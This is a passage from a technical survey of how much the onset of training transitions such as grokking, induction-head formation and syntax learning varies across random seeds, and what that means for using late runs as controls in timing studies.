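Two papers from 2026 report CVs directly, with very different results. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained plain networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and defined onset as the first step with test accuracy above 95%. Most of the study used one seed per setting, but Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The median CV was 8%, and the text gives a maximum of 18%, for a setting near the boundary beyond which grokking fails.

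The accompanying table, however, lists a CV of 68% for one setting. Those networks generalized very early, at step 350 on average, and one of the five never reached the criterion. Kataria seems to have measured accuracy every 100 steps, because four onsets at step 400 and one at step 500 would give the reported mean of 420 and standard deviation of 45. Measuring this infrequently can hide a small spread, which may be why all five runs in another fast setting have an onset of exactly 300 and a CV of zero. But the measurement interval can't produce a CV of 68% by itself, so at least one setting far from the slow end of the range had a wide spread.

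Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, studied a different transition. A four-layer transformer reads a string with K possible answers, followed by a selector that indicates the right one. At first the network does not use the selector and assigns equal probability to the K answers, which holds the loss at log K. After a long plateau it starts to use the selector, and the loss drops towards zero. Onset is the first step at which the loss falls below half of log K. With three seeds in each of nine conditions, the CV of onset ranged from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%.

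| Study | Task and network | Runs | Onset criterion | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Image classification, ResNet18 without normalization or residual connections | 40 | Held-out accuracy above 40% | 13% on the fast path, 41% on the slow path, about 50% overall |
| Kataria | Modular addition and division, two hidden layers | 10 settings × 5 seeds | Test accuracy above 95% | Median 8%, stated maximum 18%, one table entry of 68% |
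| Sahasrabudhe | Choosing among K answers, four-layer transformer | 9 conditions × 3 seeds | Loss below half of log K | 22% to 71%, median 31% |

The arithmetic itself does not explain Kataria's low figures. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) also uses addition modulo 113, but with a one-layer transformer, and reports grokking after an average of 5,538 epochs over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,977 (a CV of 54%).

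One likely reason is the difference in noise at each training step. Kataria's networks processed the entire training set at every step, so batch sampling added no noise, and runs with different seeds differed mainly in their initial weights. Sahasrabudhe's transformer trained on random batches of 128 examples, often at high learning rates. What happens during the delay may also differ. In Kataria's runs the weights shrank steadily between memorization and generalization, whereas Sahasrabudhe describes the plateau as a nearly flat region where the weights wander until they happen to reach a downward slope.

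Closeness to failure is another possible explanation. Sahasrabudhe's figures come from experiments designed to find the learning rate at which training stops working, and Kataria's stated maximum also lies near a boundary. But Sahasrabudhe's largest CVs did not occur closest to failure. The CV was between 22% and 31% in the four conditions with the highest learning rate at which all seeds succeeded, and between 23% and 71% in the other five, where the learning rate was safer. Selection may explain part of this, because the figures leave out every condition in which any seed failed to converge within 50,000 steps, and those conditions contained the slowest runs.

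Finally, three seeds give a very imprecise estimate of spread. If onsets are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs goes from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With five runs, the upper end is still nearly three times the estimate. A median over nine or ten conditions is more reliable than any single entry, so the gap between 8% and 31% is probably real, but the extremes of 0% and 71% deserve little weight.

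All these spreads are modest compared with the effect of changing the settings. Kataria found that doubling the share of the data used for training made grokking start about four times earlier, and that random initialization accounted for only 1–2% of the variation in the logarithm of onset across the whole study.

### Grokking as a rate

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports how many seeds grok at all, which a CV doesn't show because it describes only the runs that changed. Ootani further trained Glimmer-1-Base, a language model with 11,856 weights, on sums modulo 10. Every run starts from the same published weights, so the seed determines only which sums are in the training set and the order they appear in. A run counts as grokked if its accuracy on held-out sums ever reaches 70%.

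The share of seeds that grokked depended heavily on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1, and 0% at 1.0, where the shrinkage prevented the model from learning anything. Across ten seeds at 0.1, the transition came as early as about epoch 320 and as late as about epoch 760.

Ootani then changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Ootani ran each of 300 seeds once with one thread and once with four. The number of runs that grokked was similar, at 74 and 81, but 49 seeds grokked with one thread count and not the other. With seed 57, the best accuracy on held-out sums was 80% on one thread and zero on four, and with seed 132 it rose from 25% to 100%. Switching from a CPU to a GPU similarly changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, while the total numbers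 that grokked were 86 and 85.

For these seeds, grokking depends on chance differences that the seed number does not determine. This might help a causal comparison. The 49 pairs have the same initial weights, training examples and batch order, and initially differ only in rounding, so they are better matched than runs A and B could be. The match is still imperfect, because the rounding differences may eventually change other things besides grokking.

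The rates also depend on Ootani's limit of 1,500 epochs per run, because a seed that had not grokked by then might have done so later. At a decay of 0.01, the 73% of runs that failed could include both slow seeds and seeds that would never grok.

### The same score, different rules

Most runs in grokking experiments will plausibly learn the same solution eventually, whereas runs in out-of-distribution tests often end up with different ones.

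In the best-known early example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that the second follows from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

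Those scores cannot show whether the weaker models were simply behind in training. A later analysis by Juneja and colleagues suggests that they were not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that this analysis found the models that relied on shared words and those that used grammar in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of low-loss weight settings that training can leave only by passing through settings with higher loss. More ordinary training might therefore never have moved a model from one group to the other.

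Here too, the size of the differences depends on the set-up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on the same task. After correcting for the limited number of test questions, the larger model's error rate had about 100 times as much variance between runs. This correction matters for small effects. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points in true accuracy.

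Image models show the same split. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same, and tested them on new types of object. Most seeds of their best transformer scored close to 100%, but one in five did substantially worse, as did two of five seeds of another network. No other combination of model and training data showed this split.

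#### Competing grammars

The question task from the introduction shows most clearly how such differences develop. Its two rules are linear (move the first auxiliary verb) and hierarchical (move the main auxiliary verb, as English requires). Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures for 300,000 steps and tested the networks every 2,000 steps. Every run answered the familiar type of question perfectly. In the runs they plotted from start to finish, accuracy on the new sentences was 0% when the training loss levelled off, so all of these networks began with the linear rule. Accuracy then climbed to 100% in some runs and swung up and down in others, in a few cases until training ended.

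To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues used total variation, the average absolute change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|,

where T is the set of checkpoints. Over 150 checkpoints, a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. A run that moves by 40 percentage points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.4. Nearly all the runs with low total variation finished at either 0% or 100%, whichever mixture they had trained on. In other words, a run became stable only by settling on one rule.

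The mix of training sentences determined how often each outcome occurred. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", favoured the hierarchical rule, while others favoured the linear rule. When one type dominated, most seeds settled on the corresponding rule, but when 10% of the sentences were of the linear type, the stable runs split into two groups. The variety of the interrupted sentences also mattered. When they came in fewer than about five grammatical patterns, the networks memorized the patterns. With 5 to 20 patterns, many runs oscillated, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

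#### Two peaks in hundreds of runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough seeds to plot the whole distribution of results. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They also trained 250 seeds at each size on a counting task. At many sizes the results formed two peaks, one for runs that failed on longer problems and one for runs that largely succeeded, with few runs in between.

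As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily conclude, wrongly, that models below that size cannot learn the skill. All-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the two peaks, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the hardest digit of each answer.

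They found something similar in a real language model. Training one from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every model scored close to zero. At 10%, the models fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher.

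A score of zero on a four-option test means that a model isn't giving valid answers, so the gap between the groups mostly reflects whether a model had relearned the exam's format, and to a lesser extent its knowledge of the subjects. The 80 runs also shared nearly all their initial weights, which made them more alike than 80 separately trained models would be and makes their sharp split a stronger result. Models three times the size showed no such split with 10% exam questions.

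Zhao and colleagues measured performance at the end of training, not the step at which each run changed. Their two peaks therefore show that seeds differ, but not whether the runs in the lower peak were slow or permanently stuck. Their grammar experiments hint that some runs may be stuck. They trained 80 seeds per condition on the question task for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had, and some six-layer networks still scored 0% on the new sentences, even when all the supporting sentences favoured the hierarchical rule.

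### Late or never

A run that will change later looks the same as one that never will. If training stops before a run changes, statisticians call its onset censored, meaning they know only that it did not occur before the last step. In Kataria's main study, 59 of 356 runs still had not changed after 150,000 steps. Kataria suggests that below a certain weight decay, memorization is a stable end point, so no amount of training would produce generalization. This might be right, but the network in the original grokking paper took close to a million steps to answer nearly everything correctly, so 150,000 steps are too few to tell.

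One proposed sign that a network will grok later is a fall in its spectral entropy, which measures how widely its internal patterns spread over different directions. In the transformers in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), spectral entropy fell below a fixed threshold before they grokked. It also fell well below that threshold in a simpler network without attention, which did not grok. So even a sign that reliably precedes grokking in one type of network may not distinguish networks that will grok later from those that won't in another type.

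The difference matters because the two kinds of run make different controls. Let p be the proportion of seeds that will eventually change, and S(t) the proportion of those whose onset comes after step t. The unchanged runs at step t then make up (1 − p) + p·S(t) of all runs, and the proportion of them that will never change is

(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p·S(t)].

Suppose that 30 of 100 seeds never change and that the onsets of the other 70 are spread evenly between steps 5,000 and 12,000. At step 7,500, 75 runs have not changed, and 30 of them (40%) never will. By step 11,000, only 40 unchanged runs remain, and 75% of them never will change. After step 12,000, the only controls left are the 30 runs that never change. The average behaviour of the control group can therefore drift because its membership changes, even if nothing happens inside any of the runs.

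Runs that never change can still serve as controls if the parallel-trends assumption holds for them. But a network that has settled on the linear rule has arguably undergone a different change. Comparing it with a network that has learned the hierarchical rule measures the difference between the two rules, which is worth studying but is a separate question from the effect of timing. Measuring the effect of timing requires runs that are all heading for the same change.

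To get such runs, a researcher can train each control until it changes and discard those that never do. This requires longer runs, and the conclusions then apply only to seeds that change. The learning rate schedule also needs care. Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both reduced the learning rate linearly over the run, so a network still on the linear rule near the end had little chance to leave it. With a longer schedule or a constant learning rate, some of those networks might have changed late.

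The alternative is to use a training recipe under which every seed makes the transition. Ootani's results suggest a weight decay of 0.1 rather than 0.01, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest more varied sentences. However, if onset times vary most where some seeds begin to fail, as Kataria's stated maximum suggests, then a recipe that never fails will also tend to have a narrower spread of onset times.

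Some seeds may also show no delay between memorization and generalization. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes 190 runs on arithmetic modulo 199, with ten seeds at each of 19 model widths. Of these, 157 showed no delay, 30 showed one, and 3 were unresolved when training stopped at 5,000 epochs. At one width, seven of the ten seeds had a delay and at least one had none. All of these runs may have usable onsets, but a study of what happens between memorization and generalization could not use most of them.

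### Runs that switch back

The term g(t − τ) in the equation for a run's outcome assumes that the run changes once and stays changed. This fits Sahasrabudhe's results, where none of 24 successful runs near the boundary of failure went back to ignoring the selector. But *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that if training continues long enough after grokking, test accuracy can fall again, a phenomenon it calls anti-grokking. The step at which this happens varies from seed to seed. A study could stop training before then, so that each run has a single onset.

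The oscillating runs on the question task are harder to deal with. Suppose a run's accuracy on the new sentences is 0% at step 50,000, 80% at 60,000, 10% at 70,000 and 90% at 80,000. If we date the onset by the first time accuracy crosses 50%, it falls between steps 50,000 and 60,000, so the run counts as changed at step 70,000 even though it behaves like a control there. Using the last crossing instead would make the run a control at step 60,000, when it mostly followed the hierarchical rule. Ootani's criterion, the best accuracy a run ever reaches, would count the run as changed without showing that its accuracy oscillated.

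Requiring several good checkpoints in a row removes brief fluctuations, but a run with repeated long swings still has no single onset, so the timing comparison has to exclude it. Researchers could use total variation to identify such runs, provided they fix the cut-off before looking at the behaviour under study and report how many seeds it removes. If the oscillating runs also misbehave most, excluding them would make the transition look safer than it is.

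## Language-model pretraining runs: induction heads and syntax across seeds

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. One run costs far more than a grokking experiment, so researchers comparing seeds usually depend on suites, which are sets of runs that one group trained with the same recipe but different seeds. The runs in a suite can serve as controls for each other only if the gaps between their transition onsets are larger than the gaps between saved checkpoints.

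### Four suites

PolyPythias, the source of the gender-agreement example, has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues released 154 checkpoints per run: one from before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The seed determines both the initial weights and which data goes into each batch.

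They also describe three earlier suites. MultiBERTs consists of 25 reproductions of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. All 25 finished models are public, but only five have intermediate checkpoints. Karamcheti and colleagues trained ten GPT-2 models, at two sizes, and saved 600 checkpoints of each. Madaan and colleagues trained the largest models, ten runs of Llama-2-7B, but have not released them.

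| Suite | Weights | Runs | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | 154 per run, including the first and last |
| MultiBERTs | One size (BERT-base) | 25 | 28, for 5 runs only |
| GPT-2 (Karamcheti and colleagues) | 124 and 355 million | 10 in all | 600 per run |
| Llama-2-7B (Madaan and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10 | 21, unreleased |

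The Llama runs lasted 210 billion tokens. If their 21 checkpoints are evenly spaced, they are 10 billion tokens apart. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens, so all ten Llama runs may have formed them before the first checkpoint.

### Changes in the weights of 50 models

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases of training by fitting a five-state hidden Markov model to the runs of each size. Hu and colleagues had applied the same kind of model to modular addition. Nearly all the runs went through the states in the same order. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across seeds of the time of each transition, in thousands of steps. The figures for the largest size leave out seeds 3 and 4, whose training loss spiked.

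| Weights | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

(The paper's text places the second and third changes before step 10,000, which doesn't match these figures.)

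At the four smaller sizes, the CV is at most 14% for the first change and at most 6% for the third and fourth. The CV of zero at 160 million weights means that all ten runs were first recorded in the new state at the same checkpoint, step 2,000. Since the previous checkpoint was at step 1,000, the steps at which the runs actually changed could still differ by several hundred.

The 410-million-weight models are very different, in that the standard deviation of the step at which they first change is larger than the mean. Since no run can change before step 0, a few very late runs must have pulled the mean up. For example, six runs changing at about step 6,000 and two at about step 55,000 would produce the published figures.

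These state changes probably weren't changes in what the models could do, because the states describe the weights and not capabilities. That would make them less useful as a natural experiment than changes in capability. The eight runs with scattered state changes finished with similar accuracy, and the only two outliers in accuracy were seeds 3 and 4, which the table leaves out. At 160 million weights, the time runs spent in each state explained only 3% of the variation in their final performance. A five-state model may also divide a smooth drift in the weights into several stretches, as it did with the image networks that Hu and colleagues found to be very insensitive to the seed.

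Van der Wal and colleagues propose comparing the state changes with the formation of circuits such as induction heads. But they warn that the early changes "may occur too consistently across seeds" to reveal much about any connection between the two, and that researchers may need to intervene in training instead.

Runs with such similar timing can still differ in other ways. The same paper measures how often two seeds choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because the models all started with the same wrong default answers, and then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. This is a problem for a timing study, because the seeds differ in u, the part of a run's outcome that can confound the comparison, but hardly differ in τ, the onset time, which needs to vary for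 the comparison to work.

### A formula for the onset of induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tried to predict from the training settings alone when induction heads would form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size B (sequences per step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence).

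To date the transition, they showed each saved model a random string of tokens twice in a row. They measured how much attention each head paid, at each token in the second copy, to whatever had followed the same token in the first. They then fitted three straight segments to the best head's score over training: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The onset was the point where the flat start met the rise. After adding six Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, they had 35 onsets and obtained

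onset in steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

According to this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before onset by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Model size had no detectable effect.

Aoyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets measured in tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is steps × B × C. The same B and C appear in both the prediction and the observation, and their product varied about 4,000-fold. When they instead predicted steps for models they had left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

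For six combinations of batch and context size, they trained two more seeds, and the onsets agreed closely. The means and standard deviations they give appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. The table converts them and adds the interval between checkpoints at that point in training.

| Batch size | Context size | Mean onset, steps | Mean onset, million tokens | CV over three seeds | Checkpoint gap as share of onset |
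|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 | 14% | 48% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 | 15% | 36% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 | 7% | 19% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 | 2% | 11% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 | 5% | 79% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 | 8% | 23% |

The settings affect the onset far more than the seed does. Across these six combinations, the onset step varies 25-fold, while seeds within a combination typically differ by less than 10%. The formula's errors can also be larger than the differences between seeds. For a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, it predicts an onset at about step 1,300, but the three seeds averaged 970.

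The CVs are rough because each comes from only three seeds (Howe's induction experiment, in the next section, has 30). In every row, the gap between checkpoints is also larger than the apparent spread in onsets across seeds, so the onsets depend on lines fitted between widely spaced measurements. The close agreement shows that the seeds have similar learning curves at this resolution, but the true onsets could be either more or less scattered than these estimates.

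The two largest CVs come from the shortest contexts in the table. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer produced no induction heads, probably because such short passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens. Perhaps the onset of induction heads varies more near the point where they stop forming, as Kataria states for grokking.

Aoyama and colleagues located that point more precisely by training one model on each of 60 mixtures of artificial text. The mixtures varied in how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Training many seeds between 20% and 30% would directly test whether onset times vary more across seeds near the point where induction heads fail to form.

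Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, also found similar development across four seeds of a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights trained for 50,000 steps. For each token in a sample of text, they estimated how changes to each of the 16 attention heads would affect the model's prediction of it, then drew maps that place tokens with similar profiles across the heads close together. As the induction heads formed, tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the others.

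Wang and colleagues describe the maps and their development as "remarkably similar across the seeds". Their main maps show the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. These steps are so far apart that runs could look much the same at each one even if their onsets differed by thousands of steps.

### The gap between steps 512 and 1,000

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula puts the start of the rise at about step 400. An induction head may take several hundred more steps to become strong.

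Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measures a later part of the rise in a single run of a Pythia model with a billion weights. Xu divides a head's attention to the correct earlier token by its average attention to other positions, and counts the head as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50. The head that is strongest at the end of training had a ratio of only 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, the highest ratio of any head in the model had reached 125.

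The onset falls between steps 512 and 1,000 by Xu's criterion (about 1.07 to 2.1 billion tokens). There are no public Pythia checkpoints between those steps. Van der Wal and colleagues did not determine when induction heads formed in each PolyPythias seed, but they noticed that the models begin to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 across tasks and seeds.

If all ten seeds of one size crossed Xu's threshold inside this gap, a researcher who dated each onset to the midpoint would record step 756 for every run, with an error of up to 244 steps either way. The measured CV would be zero even if the slowest run had taken nearly twice as many steps as the fastest.

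Neither design described earlier could work with such data. Every run changes between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so there is no checkpoint with both changed runs and unchanged controls. The slope test fails too, because every run has the same recorded onset.

We can calculate how much variation the gap could hide. If the true onsets follow a bell curve centred on step 756, the probability that all ten fall between the two checkpoints is:

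- almost 100% with a CV of 8%, Kataria's median for grokking;
- about 64% with a CV of 16%;
- about 3% with a CV of 31%, Sahasrabudhe's median.

Finding all ten onsets in the gap would therefore be good evidence against a spread as wide as Sahasrabudhe's, but it couldn't distinguish Kataria's 8% spread from no spread.

The other models in Xu's study have even less early data. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, and the first of OLMoE 1B-7B comes after 20 billion, when the model already had induction heads. Xu studied one run of each model, so the comparison shows differences between recipes, not seeds.

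Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. In Pythia, one of the two strongest heads at step 3,000 had a ratio of 164, but by the end its ratio had fallen to roughly the threshold of 50. Another head, which was not an induction head at step 3,000, finished with a ratio of 113. Dating the transition by following one head could therefore be misleading. Using the highest score of any head at each checkpoint would avoid this problem and would also work when induction heads form in different places in different seeds.

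### Syntax in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied another abrupt change, in which some of BERT's attention heads begin to link grammatically related words. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". Soon after these heads appear, BERT becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

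They trained three seeds of their own, and in all three the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, as these changes took place. To date each change, they looked for the sharpest bend in a curve f, which is the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The spacing Δ limits the precision of this method. In the worked example, Δ is 5,000 steps, so three runs that appear to change together could change a few thousand steps apart.

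Chen and colleagues found that in the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints, the attention pattern appeared and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. Grammatical ability seemed to rise over the same period. They concluded that the checkpoints were too far apart to show the timing.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the attention pattern and grammatical ability across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. Yet their interventions during training, discussed later, suggest that BERT needs the pattern to learn complex grammar. One possible explanation is that every finished model has been through the transition. Comparing them can show whether a stronger pattern helps, but not what a model would be like without it.

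Runs with similar losses can also differ internally. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues fitted their hidden Markov model to the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints. The average weight followed one path in two runs and another in the other three, before reaching roughly the same value in all five. The losses fell at nearly the same rate throughout, so a researcher who matched runs by loss would have treated all five as equivalent.

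Hu and colleagues suggest that the two paths might be related to known differences among MultiBERTs models in gender bias and in performance on new tasks. Five runs are too few to test this, because even if the two runs on one path turned out to be the two most biased, that would happen one time in ten by chance, since there are ten ways to choose two runs from five.

### What finer checkpoints could reveal

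In the public suites, early transitions happen at nearly the same time across seeds, as far as the checkpoint spacing can show. The easiest way to learn more may be to examine the GPT-2 runs of Karamcheti and colleagues. Each has 600 checkpoints, about four times as many as a PolyPythias run, but this helps only if enough of them fall in the part of training when induction heads form.

Filling the gap in PolyPythias would also take fairly little compute. The first 1,000 steps are 0.7% of a run, and van der Wal and colleagues have released the shuffled training data for each seed. A researcher could retrain the ten seeds of one model size to step 1,000 with the original learning-rate schedule, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. This would take about 7% as many training steps as one full run and would date each onset to within 10 steps.

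If the onsets had a CV of 7%, about the median in the table of batch and context sizes, their standard deviation would be around 50 steps. Ten seeds would then span about 160 steps on average, and at about eight checkpoints some runs would have changed while others had not. This would be enough to measure the spread accurately and to check whether early runs share other traits.

It would be much less useful for finding the transition's effects. The controls would run out after about 160 steps, so the comparison could detect only behaviours that respond to induction heads almost immediately. The heads may also take longer than that to form. If so, many runs would be partway through the rise at any given step, and the researcher would be comparing runs with stronger and weaker induction heads instead of runs with and without them.

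The learning rate is a further complication because in PolyPythias it is still rising at this stage, and warm-up lasts until about step 2,000. If it rises linearly, it is about 24% higher for a run that changes at step 830 than for one that changes at step 670. Usually the problem is the reverse, and late runs change at a lower learning rate.

Later transitions are easier to date with the existing checkpoints. A 1,000-step gap between checkpoints is 20% of the training before an onset at step 5,000, but 2% of the training before an onset at step 50,000. If ten seeds changed around step 72,000 with a standard deviation of 2,200 steps, as in the third state change in the smallest models, their onsets would span nearly 7,000 steps. At six or seven checkpoints, some runs would have changed and others would not.

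Sudden changes that happen so late are hard to find. Xu reports one possible case in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that direct much of their attention to the first token, regardless of the text, rose from 7% at step 56,000 to 70% at step 126,000. But the study includes only one OLMo 1B run, and in Pythia the increase was gradual.

PolyPythias offers another candidate, saturation, in which small language models get worse late in training, apparently because their internal representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary they must predict. Van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million weights. They tested accuracy only every 10,000 steps in that range, although the suite has checkpoints every 1,000. Testing the remaining checkpoints would require no new training and would show whether the decline is sudden in individual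 runs and whether it starts at different steps in different seeds.

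## Why some runs are late, and whether everything else in them is late too

A late run is a good control if only its transition is late. If the run learns everything slowly, it will also be behind the early runs in behaviours unrelated to the transition, and we will wrongly attribute that gap to the transition. To judge which is more likely, we need to know what makes a run late.

### Waiting on a plateau

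Probability theory has two simple models of a random wait. In one, the network sits in a dip in the loss landscape until training noise pushes it over a barrier. *Noise-induced phase slips, log-periodic oscillations, and the Gumbel distribution* (2014) describes a proof by Day that the distribution of such waits approaches an exponential as the noise gets weaker. Exponential waits are memoryless, so a run that has waited 5,000 steps is no closer to changing than one that has just entered the dip. The coefficient of variation of an exponential wait is 100%, larger than any measured in small models.

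The other model starts the network near a saddle, a level point from which the landscape falls away in at least one direction. The network's displacement in that direction grows in proportion to its own size. If it starts at x₀ and grows at rate r, it reaches a size of 1 at

t = (1/r) log(1/|x₀|).

Suppose x₀ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation δ. The wait then has a standard deviation of 1.11/r whatever δ is, while its mean, (log(1/δ) + 0.64)/r, grows as δ shrinks. The CV is therefore 21% for δ = 0.01, 15% for δ = 0.001 and 8% for δ = 0.000001, which is much closer to the measured values.

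If a network starts exactly on the saddle, training noise supplies the displacement, and the delays follow the same pattern. *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem, a Survey* (2014) reports that the exit time grows logarithmically as the noise weakens, and *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem* (2011) describes a random correction that settles into a fixed distribution. So we can't tell from the shape of the spread whether the initial weights or the first noisy steps made a run late. In both cases, the delay is largely settled early, because the displacement grows predictably once it exceeds the noise.

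Sahasrabudhe found a saddle in the task with K possible answers, but the direction leading out of it was hundreds of times shallower than the steepest direction. On the plateau, successive movements of the weights were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). At the transition, the similarity rose to about 0.8. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, which adds noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, whereas in both simple models noise should shorten it. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to noise pushing the weights mostly along steep directions, which do not lead out. These figures come from one seed per setting, but the trend was the same at every learning rate that worked. If the explanation is right, chance keeps affecting a run throughout the plateau.

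### Late from the start

In other accounts, the delay follows almost entirely from a run's starting conditions. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on lists of items with labels, followed by one item from the list. The network could find the label by looking back through the list or by memorizing the label of every item in the training set. In their simplified version of the network, the time it takes to learn to look back is roughly

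onset ≈ N√(2π) · e^(−β₀),

where N is the length of the list and β₀ is the initial strength with which attention matches an item to its earlier copy. Because β₀ is in the exponent, small differences between seeds produce a long tail of late runs. A standard deviation of 0.3 in β₀ would give a CV of 31%.

In the full transformer, with about 100 seeds at each list length N, the onsets had the predicted long tail and their median rose in proportion to N. With a fixed training set of about 10,000 items, about 250 seeds split into two groups. Some runs learned to look back fairly soon, and the rest still had not after 450,000 iterations. According to the theory, the runs that had not learned it had memorized the labels first, which removed most of the pressure to learn anything else. Lateness and permanent failure can therefore have the same cause.

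Initial weights may also determine which mechanism a run develops. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that sharp boundaries separated the starting points that led to different circuits in a simplified transformer.

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, give two models simple enough to yield a formula for the distribution of grokking times. Both use the whole training set at every step, so nothing random happens after training begins. The simpler one places two classes of points on a line, with a gap from −ε to ε between them. Training moves a dividing point b towards x̄, the average position of the training examples. The training error reaches zero when b passes the nearest training example of the positive class, at position m, and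 the test error reaches zero when b enters the gap. Without regularization, the delay between the two is

log[(m − x̄) / (ε − x̄)].

With ε = 1 and m = 3, the delay is 1.6 units of training time if x̄ is 0.5, and 5.3 if x̄ is 0.99. If x̄ is above 1, the network never generalizes. The initial position of b affects when the run generalizes, but it doesn't affect the delay as long as b starts beyond the nearest example. The remaining differences between runs come from the choice of training examples.

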